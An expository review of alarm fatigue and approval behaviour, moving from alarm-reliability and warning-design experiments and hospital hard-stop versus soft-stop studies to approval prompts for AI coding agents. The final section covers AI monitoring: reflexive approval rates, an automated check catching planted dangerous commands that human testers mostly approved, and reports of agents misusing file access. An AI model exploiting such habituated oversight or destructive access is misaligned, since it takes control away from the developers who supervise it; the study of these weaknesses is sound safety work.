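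*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found matching less common. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised with feedback, then learned the exact figures. They could not check whether an alarm was true.

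On average, students answered more alarms when the alarms were more reliable, from about 16% in the least reliable group to nearly all in the two most reliable. These averages suggested that students matched their response rates to the alarms' reliability, but 35 of the 56 students answered almost every alarm or almost none. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

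Repetition alone cannot explain this pattern. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, so it would have sounded about 42 times per 100 containers in the least reliable group and 73 times in the most reliable. The students who received the most alarms also responded to the largest share of them. In sessions under half an hour, reliability affected responses much more than the number of alarms did.

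In a second experiment, 80 other students could check whether an alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on a second paid task. With this option, students rarely ignored alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second part of the experiment. Students in the group with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them. But checking took time away from the second task, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 19% fewer orders on it than their counterparts in the first experiment.

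People who distrust an alarm may therefore still notice it, and they will look into it if checking takes little effort. In a third experiment, lengthening the check from 8 to 14 seconds made little difference, but in a fourth, the workload from other tasks affected the result.

In Meyer's terms, false alarms should reduce compliance with an alarm's signals, while missed dangers should reduce reliance on its silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) examined whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Manzey and colleagues cite the later journal version as evidence that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance. In their own first experiment, however, students kept trusting the system's silence when most of its alarms were false, provided it missed few faults. This matters to designers who accept more false alarms to catch more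 dangers, because the trade-off is worse if false alarms also reduce trust in the system's silence.

### Herley's arithmetic

Some people may ignore security advice because following it isn't worth the effort. Herley (2009) argued this in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, using estimates for the United States. He put annual losses from phishing at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, he calculated, even advice that eliminated phishing should take no more than 2.6 minutes a year to follow.

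The common advice to inspect web addresses takes far longer. If everyone spent a minute a day on it, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses. Herley's general condition is that advice is worthwhile only if

ΔCost < Δp × H,

where ΔCost is the added effort, Δp is the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. Suppose an attack hits 1% of people each year and costs each victim ten hours. Advice that prevented it completely could take at most one second a day before it wasted more time than it saved.

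Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved anyone from harm, and concluded that practically all such errors were false alarms. Phishing sites at the time seldom used certificates, so they did not trigger the errors. He also noted that banks usually refunded victims, which left customers with even less to gain from being careful.

Bruce Schneier welcomed the argument in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (Schneier on Security, 2009), writing that the paper "sounds like me". *Rational Ignorance* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009) was just as approving.

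Current losses show the most people could gain from extra caution, but this arithmetic leaves out the value of the caution they already exercise. Phishers might have taken far more than $60 million if people had never looked at addresses. Similarly, Herley explained that attackers avoided certificates because they did not want to trigger the warning. If so, the warning had some value as a deterrent, even though nobody saw one about a real attack.

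A warning also takes less time than standing advice, because people spend time on it only when it appears. Within Herley's 2.6 minutes, a person could read about 15 warnings a year at ten seconds each. His argument is strongest against daily chores and frequent false warnings, and much weaker against a rare, accurate warning.

His calculation is also less reassuring when the person who saves time is not the person who is harmed. A doctor who dismisses an alert saves a few seconds, but the patient bears the risk. An employee who opens a dangerous file may expose the whole company. Dismissing warnings can make sense for such people even when it does more harm than good overall.

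The arithmetic also doesn't show that people reason this way. Students in Manzey's study behaved roughly as it predicts, ignoring unreliable alarms when they couldn't check them and checking them when they could. But students in Vance's study responded to changes in the warnings' appearance that had no bearing on what they stood to gain or lose. Both processes seem to be real, and they probably work together in daily life.

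### Making people look at the decisive text

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that draw attention to the important part of a message. In one experiment, 2,277 people who were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Some designs kept the install button inactive until the person waited or did something with the publisher's name.

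Another experiment tested the effect of many repetitions. People spent several minutes dismissing the same box. Its only answer was "yes", and a line of text counted the boxes so far. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The last column of the table gives the share of people who pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

| Design | Installed, real publisher | Installed, fake publisher | Noticed the change after many repeats |
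|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Second pop-up asking the person to look | 68% | 55% | Not tested |
| Moving highlight and a delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Retyping the text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

With the plain box, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real one. The best designs halved fake installations and hardly affected real ones, so they improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious. The extra pop-up, which took one click to dismiss, achieved much less.

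Yellow text worked well the first time people saw it, but after repetition it worked no better than plain text. A test that shows each person a warning only once can therefore make a design look much more effective than it will be in daily use.

The repetition experiment could not show how much attention people had lost, because everyone in it saw the box many times. *Harder to Ignore*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw the box fewer times. When the box had no special design, more repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change. Some of the designs that delayed people also became less effective with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the text itself did not.

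People can look at the decisive text in a warning and still make an unsafe choice. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software, 23 could later identify the name. In pilot tests, people who spotted the misspelling but went ahead often said their antivirus software would protect them.

Forcing people to engage can also discourage them from doing harmless things. In a smaller experiment on permission requests, retyping cut approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Increasing a delay from five seconds to ten reduced approvals of both kinds, which suggests that the added time annoyed people rather than helping them judge. One design, which required people to sweep the mouse across the text, still added three or four seconds each time after they had learned the procedure.

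### Choosing a remedy

Changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation but not false alarms. If 99 of every 100 warnings are false, a design that makes people read them all mostly wastes their time and gives them good reason to resent it. A more accurate detector also helps little if people no longer look at its warnings. A hospital that removes most of its false alerts may therefore need to change how the remaining ones look, so that doctors notice the change.

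Where false alarms are unavoidable, giving people a quick way to check each warning seems more useful than wording it more strongly. A drug alert, for example, could show the patient's latest blood test. Some people understand the danger and still think heeding the warning isn't worth the effort. For them, the designer has to reduce the effort, shift some of the harm onto the person deciding, or accept that they may be right and remove the warning.

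Showing fewer warnings is the safest choice when it is unclear why people stopped reading them. It lets their attention recover, and it also raises the share of warnings that are true if the designer removes the least reliable ones first. The tiered alerts at the Boston hospital worked similarly.

### Practice in saying yes

People can't overlook an approval prompt as they can an icon, but they can answer it without reading it. If the answer is nearly always yes, each prompt reinforces the habit of approving, and the immediate reward is that work resumes. A wrong approval usually has no visible consequence at the time, so nothing interrupts the habit.

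The repetition experiment closely resembles this situation. People had to click to dismiss the box, and "yes" was the right answer every time until the text changed. They became much faster as they went on, and with the plain box, only 14% gave the new answer immediately. The Therac-25 operators who learned to press "P" had months of similar practice. Developers who supervise coding agents also catch fewer bad actions as a long session goes on.

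People stop reading warnings both because they distrust them and because of the time they take to read. Suppose one approval prompt in 200 should be refused. Someone who approves every prompt is right 99.5% of the time. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, finding the one bad action takes about 33 minutes. That time is worth spending to prevent the deletion of a company's database, but the person approving spends it every day and may never see a deletion.

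A stricter block would not solve this problem if the same person could still release it out of habit. A better design would ask less often and make the rare dangerous approval feel different from routine ones, for instance by requiring the person to type the name of the database they are about to delete. Adding even a four-second step to all 200 prompts would take 13 minutes, and people would have a strong motive to switch it off. They might also start completing the step automatically. The designs that resisted habituation in the laboratory were tested in a task of about five minutes, not over months of daily work.

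## Hospital hard stops reassessed, 2010 to 2026

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. Hard stops would prevent this, but their value depends on how many of the overrides were mistakes and whether patients do better when software blocks an order. Override rates don't show either. Since 2010, researchers have checked patients' records to see whether overrides were justified, and hospitals have compared hard stops with weaker alerts for both drugs and laboratory tests.

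### Were the overrides mistakes?

A reviewer, usually a pharmacist or physician, judges whether an override was appropriate by comparing the doctor's reason with the patient's chart and with criteria based on published guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, 15 of which reported such judgments. Reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The share also varied with the type of alert, as three of the studies illustrate.

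| Type of alert | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% appropriate | 94% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 84% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 27% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 57% | 14% |

Reviewers in all three studies accepted most allergy overrides. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, or that an allergy to a related drug posed little risk. Even in a study of alerts for "definite" anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction, doctors overrode 46% of the alerts for inpatients, and reviewers agreed with 84% of these overrides. Some recorded allergies were wrong, and some patients were getting the drug under a protocol meant to build up their tolerance.

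Poly and colleagues therefore recommend soft stops for allergy alerts, and hard stops for alerts about interactions, kidney function and older patients. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, recommends hard stops for the more serious allergy alerts too. Both could be right, since even if most allergy alerts are false, there can still be a few that nobody should override.

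Reviewers accepted a much smaller share of interaction overrides among outpatients than in intensive care. Intensive care staff watch their patients constantly, so a doctor's promise to monitor for side effects is more believable there. But the setting cannot explain the whole difference. The Boston study by Slight and colleagues shared several authors with the outpatient study in the table and covered the same years, yet its reviewers accepted 68% of outpatient interaction overrides.

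Each team wrote its own criteria, and a small change in them can greatly change the result. If Slight and colleagues had rejected every override whose stated reason the record did not support, such as an unkept promise to monitor the patient, their figure would have fallen from 68% to 47% at most. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the criteria consistently.

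Doctors may be right to override the alerts they override most. In the outpatient study, they overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers agreed with the allergy overrides far more often. Ray and colleagues argue that alert fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert. If doctors instead misjudge one type, stating the severity of those alerts more clearly may help more than showing fewer alerts.

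Inappropriate overrides seem to lead to more harm. In the later intensive care study, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. These figures include events that could have happened but did not, and reviewers who could see that a patient fared badly may have judged the doctor more harshly. Even so, a block that stopped only the inappropriate overrides would probably prevent some harm. But the software cannot identify those overrides, so a hard stop blocks the appropriate ones as well.

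### A password from the pharmacist

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan uses a near hard stop when a doctor orders two drugs that, according to their package inserts, should not be combined. To go ahead, the doctor must contact a hospital pharmacist for that day's password, enter it and select a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, analysed the alerts issued from December 2011 to November 2012. After merging repeats, they counted 170 alerts. Doctors cancelled the order after 59 of them (34.7%) and went ahead after the other 111 (65.3%).

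The password makes some of the usual explanations for overrides less likely. Doctors could not obtain one by reflex, and they had an expert on the line who could explain the danger. The system raised only about one alert for every 185 prescriptions, so repetition probably did little to dull their attention. However, it recorded only the passwords issued, so Nasuhara and colleagues could not tell how often doctors and pharmacists discussed the patient. They also could not analyse why doctors overrode the alerts, because nearly all selected "others" as the reason.

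The most common alert concerned statins and fibrates, which both lower blood fats but can damage muscle when taken together. Doctors overrode it 35 times and cancelled the order eight times. Other cancelled orders included dangerous pairs, such as the antifungal voriconazole with the sleeping pill triazolam, but also low-risk ones, such as iron with a remedy for diarrhoea, so danger alone does not fully explain which orders doctors cancelled. Some doctors may have cancelled because an alternative was easy to find.

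The researchers found no incident from the overridden combinations in patients' records up to 28 months later, but 111 cases are too few to rule out occasional harm. If 2.7% of such overrides caused an incident, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in 111 cases. Earlier studies had found adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides, so Hokkaido's rate could have been similar to the lowest of these. The records could also have missed harm that nobody connected with the drugs, such as muscle pain in an older patient.

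### How 1,449 alerts became 170

The hospital's log contained 1,449 alerts. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled their order, and had to order again. Others cancelled on purpose, reconsidered, then reordered the same drugs and asked for a password. Nasuhara and colleagues merged alerts that the same doctor received on the same day for the same patient and drug pair, which left 531. They then merged repeats from the patient's later visits, which left 170.

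These two steps affect the override rate in opposite ways. If a doctor cancels an order and then obtains a password on the same day, merging the cancellation and the override leaves only the override, which raises the rate. If a doctor overrides the same alert at every visit, merging those overrides into one lowers the rate. If all 361 repeats from later visits were overrides, the rate before that step was 472 out of 531, or 89%, close to the 90% in some studies of ordinary prescribing alerts.

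The 65% measures how often doctors disagreed with the block about a patient, while the 89%, if correct, measures how often the block interrupted someone without changing the prescription. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest temporarily switching off an alert that the same doctor has already overridden for the same patient and drugs. This would remove many of the interruptions without changing the 65%.

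How long researchers keep watching after an alert also matters. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a Korean study, counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who seemed to have accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The Philadelphia antibiotic trial used a much shorter window of ten minutes.

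### Hard stops compared with soft stops

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies, using "hard stop" only for blocks that a clinician cannot lift alone. Only four compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. In the fourth, both kinds of alert improved how often staff renewed orders for restraining patients, with no difference between them.

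One of the comparisons concerned duplicate laboratory tests, where blocking has worked well. *Reducing Duplicate Testing* describes a hospital system with two kinds of alert. One, which required the doctor to telephone the laboratory and justify the repeat test, was effective 92.3% of the time. The other, which let the doctor continue without giving a reason, was effective 42.6% of the time. The stricter alert saved $16.08 each time it appeared, compared with $3.52 for the other.

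A block that works at one hospital can work less well at another. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that the Cleveland Clinic's hard stop on same-day duplicate tests prevented more than 90% of such orders at its main campus but was less successful at its regional hospitals.

The review by Powers and colleagues supports the claim that hard stops are better than soft stops at changing what clinicians do, but it does not show whether patients are safer as a result. None of the studies it covered compared how often patients came to harm under the two kinds of stop. About half of the studies that measured patients' health after a hard stop found an improvement.

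The review also describes how clinicians worked around the blocks. At one hospital, a note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the template, and the hospital recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected staff of entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. In a third, doctors often completed a mandatory pain assessment in the fastest way possible, even when this produced contradictory records.

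Some of these workarounds also make patients' records less reliable. When a doctor overrides an alert, the record shows the disagreement, but a false value entered to avoid a block looks like any other value, so colleagues and other safety software may rely on it later. Hospitals whose staff accepted hard stops had usually involved them in the design and revised it quickly in response to complaints. One study attributed staff acceptance to the low frequency of its hard stops.

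The wider evidence on alerts has similar weaknesses. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 11 reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Study design also seems to matter, since 89% of the non-randomised studies found better prescribing, compared with 62% of the randomised trials. Most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal changes.

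*Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes that computerised decision support reduces medication errors (moderate certainty) and adverse drug events (low certainty). The review could not readily estimate the net effect because most studies measured either the benefits or the unintended consequences, in different circumstances.

### Fewer tests and fewer recorded infections

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients. Some people carry it without being ill, and the sensitive genetic tests that many hospitals use cannot distinguish a carrier from a patient with an infection. A carrier whose diarrhoea is caused by a laxative may therefore test positive and be given unnecessary antibiotics. American hospitals must report new positive tests and can face financial penalties for high rates.

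At Westchester Medical Center in New York, 35 of 89 patients with a positive test (39%) had received laxatives in the previous 48 hours. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, report that the hospital first introduced a soft stop telling doctors not to test such patients. For six months, a physician also asked everyone who ignored it to cancel the test. The hospital's infection measure, which compares recorded infections with the number expected, did not change. The hospital then made it impossible to order the test for a patient on laxatives, and the measure fell.

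The soft stop was unusually well supported because a colleague followed up every override. However, the colleague could only ask for a cancellation, and the infection measure did not improve. The hospital introduced the hard stop later and did not assign doctors or wards to one or the other. A comparison of the two may therefore also reflect delayed effects of training and months of reminders, as well as the change in patient numbers after the pandemic.

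The outcome is also less convincing because fewer tests can lower a recorded infection rate without any fall in infections. If a hospital performs 1,000 tests and 10% are positive, it records 100 infections. If it blocks 300 of those tests and 10% of the rest are positive, it records 70, even if just as many patients are ill. At Westchester, the number of tests similarly fell while the positive share stayed stable.

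Some of the fall may still be a real benefit. If most of the missing positives were carriers with laxative diarrhoea, the old figure was too high and the block spared patients unnecessary treatment. But it delayed diagnosis for any who also had an infection. To learn how many did, researchers would have to follow the patients whose tests the software blocked.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that an advisory alert tried in 2020 at UNC Medical Center in North Carolina had no effect. In May 2022 the hospital introduced a hard stop, with exceptions approved by a physician from its antibiotic programme, and checked for harm to patients whose doctors had requested an exception. Unlike Westchester's absolute block, this design allows for unusual patients. *Role of diagnostic stewardship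 in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports fewer tests and lower infection rates after another hard stop, with no reported harm from delayed testing.

### A kidney alert that may have done harm

Blocking can hurt patients by delaying treatment, but a large trial in Connecticut and Rhode Island casts doubt on whether advisory alerts are safer, even though anyone can ignore them. The trial tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms.

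Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals. For about half of them, a pop-up alert appeared whenever a doctor or other clinician who could place orders opened the patient's record. The alert offered a set of tests to order but did not recommend treatment for that patient. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours.

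| Within 14 days | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Deaths, four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |

Overall, the alert made no difference to patients and only slightly changed what clinicians did. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other group, and recorded the diagnosis more often in the alert group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, patients in the alert group were 1.8 times as likely to die as those in the other group.

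Chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for the extra deaths (p = 0.003). Before the alert began at the two hospitals where deaths rose, Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. At the teaching hospitals, the alert group had slightly fewer deaths, a difference that could easily be chance. The two differences almost cancel out, at about 27 deaths each. Anyone who accepts the harm as real should therefore also consider that the alert may have helped at the teaching hospitals.

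Two other findings make the harm more credible. The death rate in the comparison group at the non-teaching hospitals matched the rate two years earlier, so it was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.8 to 1.6 but did not eliminate the increase.

Wilson and colleagues could not identify the cause of the deaths. They suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded patients, but accounting for fluids or the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or pushed them to act when waiting would have been better. Larger hospitals may also have had more safeguards against the resulting mistakes. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test and warn against blaming non-teaching status itself.

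The review boards had allowed the trial without patients' consent, partly because they thought an informational alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Like the ethics board in Philadelphia, they may have underestimated the risk to patients whose doctors saw the new alert.

A later trial by Wilson's group, with more than 5,000 people, tested a more specific alert, which appeared only for patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped these drugs more often with the alert. Patients did better only in a subgroup, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the change in prescribing. Still, an alert that identifies a drug to stop gives the doctor a clearer next step than one that only gives a diagnosis.

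### Retiring alerts that no longer help

If advisory alerts can distract clinicians or provoke needless treatment, removing a useless one may benefit patients as well as save time. Hospitals have found this hard, partly because they have so many alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined alerts at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

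The most frequent alert appeared about 303,000 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It reminded them to verify the medicines a patient took at home, a task shared by pharmacists and physicians. If a physician opened the record before the pharmacist had finished, the physician saw the alert but could not yet act on it. Another alert, meant to prompt a suicide assessment, could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression rather than the reason for the admission. Staff overrode it 98% of the time.

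An expert panel attributed four of the eight most overridden long-running alerts to regulatory requirements. A hospital may have to keep such an alert even if the alert has no effect, because it is also evidence that the hospital complies with a rule. Staff cannot know that the alert is there mainly for inspectors, and may conclude that other alerts are equally unimportant.

Alerts can also become less useful without anyone changing them. At one Mayo site, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the software, but the hospital had ended universal masking around that time, and the alert no longer fitted how staff worked. An alert can also become redundant because it succeeded. CLN's *Focus on Laboratory Stewardship*, written by a hospital laboratory team, mentions an alert against unnecessary vitamin D tests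 that worked well at first and was among those still appearing more than ten years later.

Many overrides of allergy alerts are justified, so these alerts are an obvious place to start. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explores searching the patient's record for statements that the patient has tolerated the drug. Poly and colleagues recommend that alerts about drugs a patient has tolerated appear without interrupting the doctor. This is safer than removing an alert for the whole hospital, which ran into trouble at Erasmus, because the decision is made for each patient. But if a record wrongly states that a patient tolerated a drug, the system could hide a warning about a real allergy.

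### When blocking is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows when a hard stop does better than a soft stop. Let q be the share of flagged orders that are legitimate exceptions, and s the share of the remaining orders, the mistaken ones, that doctors would push through a soft stop. Let H be the average harm from a mistaken order that goes through, and D the average harm from delaying a legitimate one. If the hard stop prevents every mistaken order, it is better when

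(1 − q) × s × H > q × D.

Suppose doctors would override a soft stop on 60% of mistaken orders. If only 5% of flagged orders are legitimate exceptions, a hard stop is worthwhile unless delaying one does more than 11 times as much harm as letting a mistaken order through. If 65% are legitimate, as at Hokkaido if every override there was right, a hard stop is worthwhile only if a delay does less than about a third as much harm.

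Blocking is therefore easiest to justify when exceptions are rare and the danger is severe, as with sildenafil and nitrates, a combination the Boston clinics blocked. A hard stop can also be worthwhile for a minor problem, such as a duplicate blood test, if delay does almost no harm. Advice is easier to justify when doctors often have good reasons to go ahead and patients cannot wait, as when someone on warfarin needs an antibiotic for a serious infection, even though the combination is dangerous.

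The inequality overstates the benefit of hard stops because it assumes that nobody gets around them. If clinicians enter false data or avoid the blocked form, the hospital loses some of the benefit and introduces new errors. The inequality also requires a known value for q, but reviewers' estimates of the share of justified interaction overrides range from 0% to 95%. A hospital could estimate q for its own patients by running a soft stop first and having pharmacists review the overrides, though it would need to check patient outcomes as well as what the doctors wrote.

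Hospitals can reduce D by making a block quick to lift when a doctor has a good reason. A telephone number alone is not enough, as the delays in Philadelphia showed.

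## Approval prompts for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An approval prompt stops an AI agent until the developer responds, but the developer only has to press a key to let it continue. In practice this makes the prompt a soft stop, unlike a hard stop that a doctor must find someone else to release. During 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how developers answer these prompts. In August it stopped showing most of the prompts by default.

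### What a coding agent does and when it asks

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model chooses a first action. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of these steps and that the agent works with the developer's own access rights. The agent can therefore delete anything the developer can.

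The harness can ask the developer for approval before it carries out an action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they analysed in April 2026. Products differ in what triggers a prompt. The table shows the default settings Zhong and colleagues found for the built-in file tools of six coding agents.

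| Product | Changing files in the project | Using files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse changes |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |

Typed commands are harder to sort because the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on how the agent uses it. Most of these products compare the text of a command with a list of patterns to decide whether to allow it, refuse it or refer it to the developer.

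The developer then sees the command itself. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, someone asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a dense line of script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result. A developer who knew the syntax could work out that it would change one word. But when a command runs a separate script, even an expert cannot judge it from the prompt, which shows the script's name but not its contents.

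The Codex prompt also offered the answer "yes, and don't ask again" for that type of command. Users could therefore turn off those prompts from the prompt itself, while owners of 1974 cars had to find the right plug to disable the seat belt interlock.

### How often developers say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode is an automated check that later replaced most prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026.

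Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this because most commands are probably safe, just as an override rate alone can't show that doctors are careless. Developers may reject more commands than safety requires, because they also reject actions that are safe but unhelpful.

Users reject an agent's plans for whole tasks far more often, turning down 39% of them. A safe plan can still be too complicated or miss the point, so users have more reasons to reject it, and the two rates don't measure the same kind of care. Still, the 39% figure shows that developers don't approve everything.

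Many developers have stopped seeing prompts for some or all commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files. About 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

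These rules make the rise to 97% more surprising. If users exempt the commands they trust, the commands that still trigger a prompt should be riskier on average, and rejections should be more common. Better models may explain part of the rise, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives people less to reject.

Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share exceeded 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

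Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so both trends fit that account. However, Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, and people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard against a single destructive command. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion can finish before anyone reads that it has started. Most interruptions seem to be about steering the work. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

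### What developers report about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

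About three-quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Most said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or have full administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% would never let it delete files, perhaps because developers often have a backup.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

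Developers who checked an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code changes stay on the screen, where a developer can study and revisit them. To judge an action, the developer has to predict its effects in the middle of the work, and those effects may never appear in the code.

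Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The gap isn't proof that hearing about an incident makes people careless, because developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, in ways the adjustment missed. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible.

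Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, some describing actual damage and others only a weakness. The user's review, or lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not given enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. People seldom post about the times a prompt prevented damage, so these numbers can't measure how often approval works.

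### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To test how well people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of its automated check on the same commands.

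| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the testers caught six, whereas they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some dangerous commands are apparently hard for both people and software to detect.

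Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. This decline fits laboratory findings on habituation. But eliminating fatigue would leave most of the problem in place, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

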